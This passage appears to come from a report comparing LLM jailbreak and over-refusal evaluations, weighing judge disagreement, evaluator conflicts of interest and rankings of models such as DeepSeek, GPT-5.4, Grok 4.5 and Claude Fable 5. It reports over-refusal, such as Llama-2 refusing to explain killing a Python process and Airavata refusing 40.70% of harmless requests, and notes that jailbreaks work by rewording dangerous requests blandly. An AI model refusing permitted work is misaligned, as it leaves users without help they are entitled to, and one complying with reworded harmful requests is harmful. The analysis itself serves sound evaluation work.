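The judges agreed almost perfectly about how often models refused harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990 (Pearson's r, which compares the rates rather than their ranks). For harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of toxic prompts according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. The judges disagreed most about responses that combined a warning with some help.

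That result doesn't mean every ranking depends on the judge. Most of the models complied with very few toxic prompts, and when nearly all the rates are close to zero, a slightly stricter judge can completely change the models' order. Deniz and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between two judges on aiXamine, where the scores covered a wider range.

One of the two researchers also checked 50 responses by hand and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts add up to 88, so the researcher must have agreed with both judges on at least 38 responses, although the paper describes all 50 as cases on which the judges disagreed. This makes the check weaker evidence for the Llama judge than it seems.

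The study also compared harmful compliance with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and found almost no correlation between them across the models (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests in one benchmark but complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

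A model that refuses more requests isn't necessarily more robust, because it may refuse the wrong ones. A model that refused 40% of requests at random would stop only 40% of the harmful ones. To stop more of them without refusing more requests overall, it would have to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, apparently because of the word "kill". A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse harmless requests like this one, but may comply with a dangerous request phrased in bland language. Many jailbreaks work by rewording requests in this way.

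The correlation depends heavily on Airavata, though. Recalculated from the published rates, r is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. (The results table lists 22 models, although the paper reports 21.) The rank correlation, which limits the influence of one extreme model, is −0.32 across all 22. aiXamine's correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer harmless questions is similar. Models that refuse more do tend to comply less, but an r of −0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. An evaluator that gives credit for refusals, as ADL did, can therefore produce a very different ranking from one that counts harmful answers.

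### Who runs the tests

Most of the evaluators have some interest in the outcome. CAISI is a US government body that assesses a rival country's models. Cisco and F5 sell AI security products, and 0DIN sells software that screens prompts for attacks. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard independent, but *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes earlier FAR.AI work that led OpenAI and Google to fix problems in their models.

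An evaluator's interest in the result is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't prove bias. A security company gains if customers believe that no model is safe without extra protection, which could lead it to choose attacks with high success rates. Those attacks would make every model look worse, but the company has no obvious reason to rank Anthropic above xAI. A government body has a clearer reason to favour its own country's models. CAISI tested American models with their full safeguards and Chinese models without added safeguards, which could widen the gap between them. But it also published results that favoured Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks and DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost on most benchmarks. FAR.AI had worked with both OpenAI and Google, but Google's model still did badly in its tests.

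Developers have the most direct interest in the results when they test their own models. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. That figure, which may well be accurate, covers an attack that Anthropic already knew about and built the classifier to stop. Outsiders still need to test how the model handles new attacks.

Bias is likely if a gap between models appears only in tests by groups that benefit from it, or disappears when someone else tests the same models under the same conditions. Other signs are judges that make more mistakes in one developer's favour and evaluators that publish only unflattering results about a rival. Checking for these signs requires the raw responses and a list of unpublished tests, which evaluators rarely release in full.

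DeepSeek's weakness passes the first of these checks. Cisco and a university found it, as did CAISI, FAR.AI and the Qatari researchers behind aiXamine, and these groups don't share one commercial or national interest. In F5's August ranking of 31 models, V4-Pro came 22nd and V4-Flash 28th. The tests aren't completely independent, because many evaluators use the same public attacks and harmful requests. The results also don't all agree, since R1 made F5's top ten in November 2025.

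Groups with different interests also find large gaps between American companies' models, and national rivalry can't explain those gaps. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5, and F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August. Gemini 3 Pro did badly in both Cisco's and F5's tests, and FAR.AI easily jailbroke its successor. These gaps, like the one between DeepSeek's models and the most robust American ones, are large enough to persist when the evaluator changes.

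Smaller differences between models usually aren't consistent across evaluators. The order of the Claude models changes from one test to the next, as does that of the GPT-5.4 family. Even GLM-5.2's advantage over DeepSeek is uncertain, because F5 ranked GLM-5.2 24th, between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash. F5's scores for a model can change by more than ten points in a month, so a gap of that size in a single ranking is weak grounds for choosing a model.

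Only F5 has results for both of the small firm's candidates. It gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95.42 in May and ranked V4-Flash fourth from the bottom in August. Other evaluators' results for DeepSeek make it likely that this gap is real. The firm could save money by choosing GPT-5.4 Mini instead of GPT-5.4, but Cisco's and F5's results conflict on which of the two is easier to jailbreak. Mini was about half as easy to break as GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations, but it scored eight points lower than GPT-5.4 in F5's May results.
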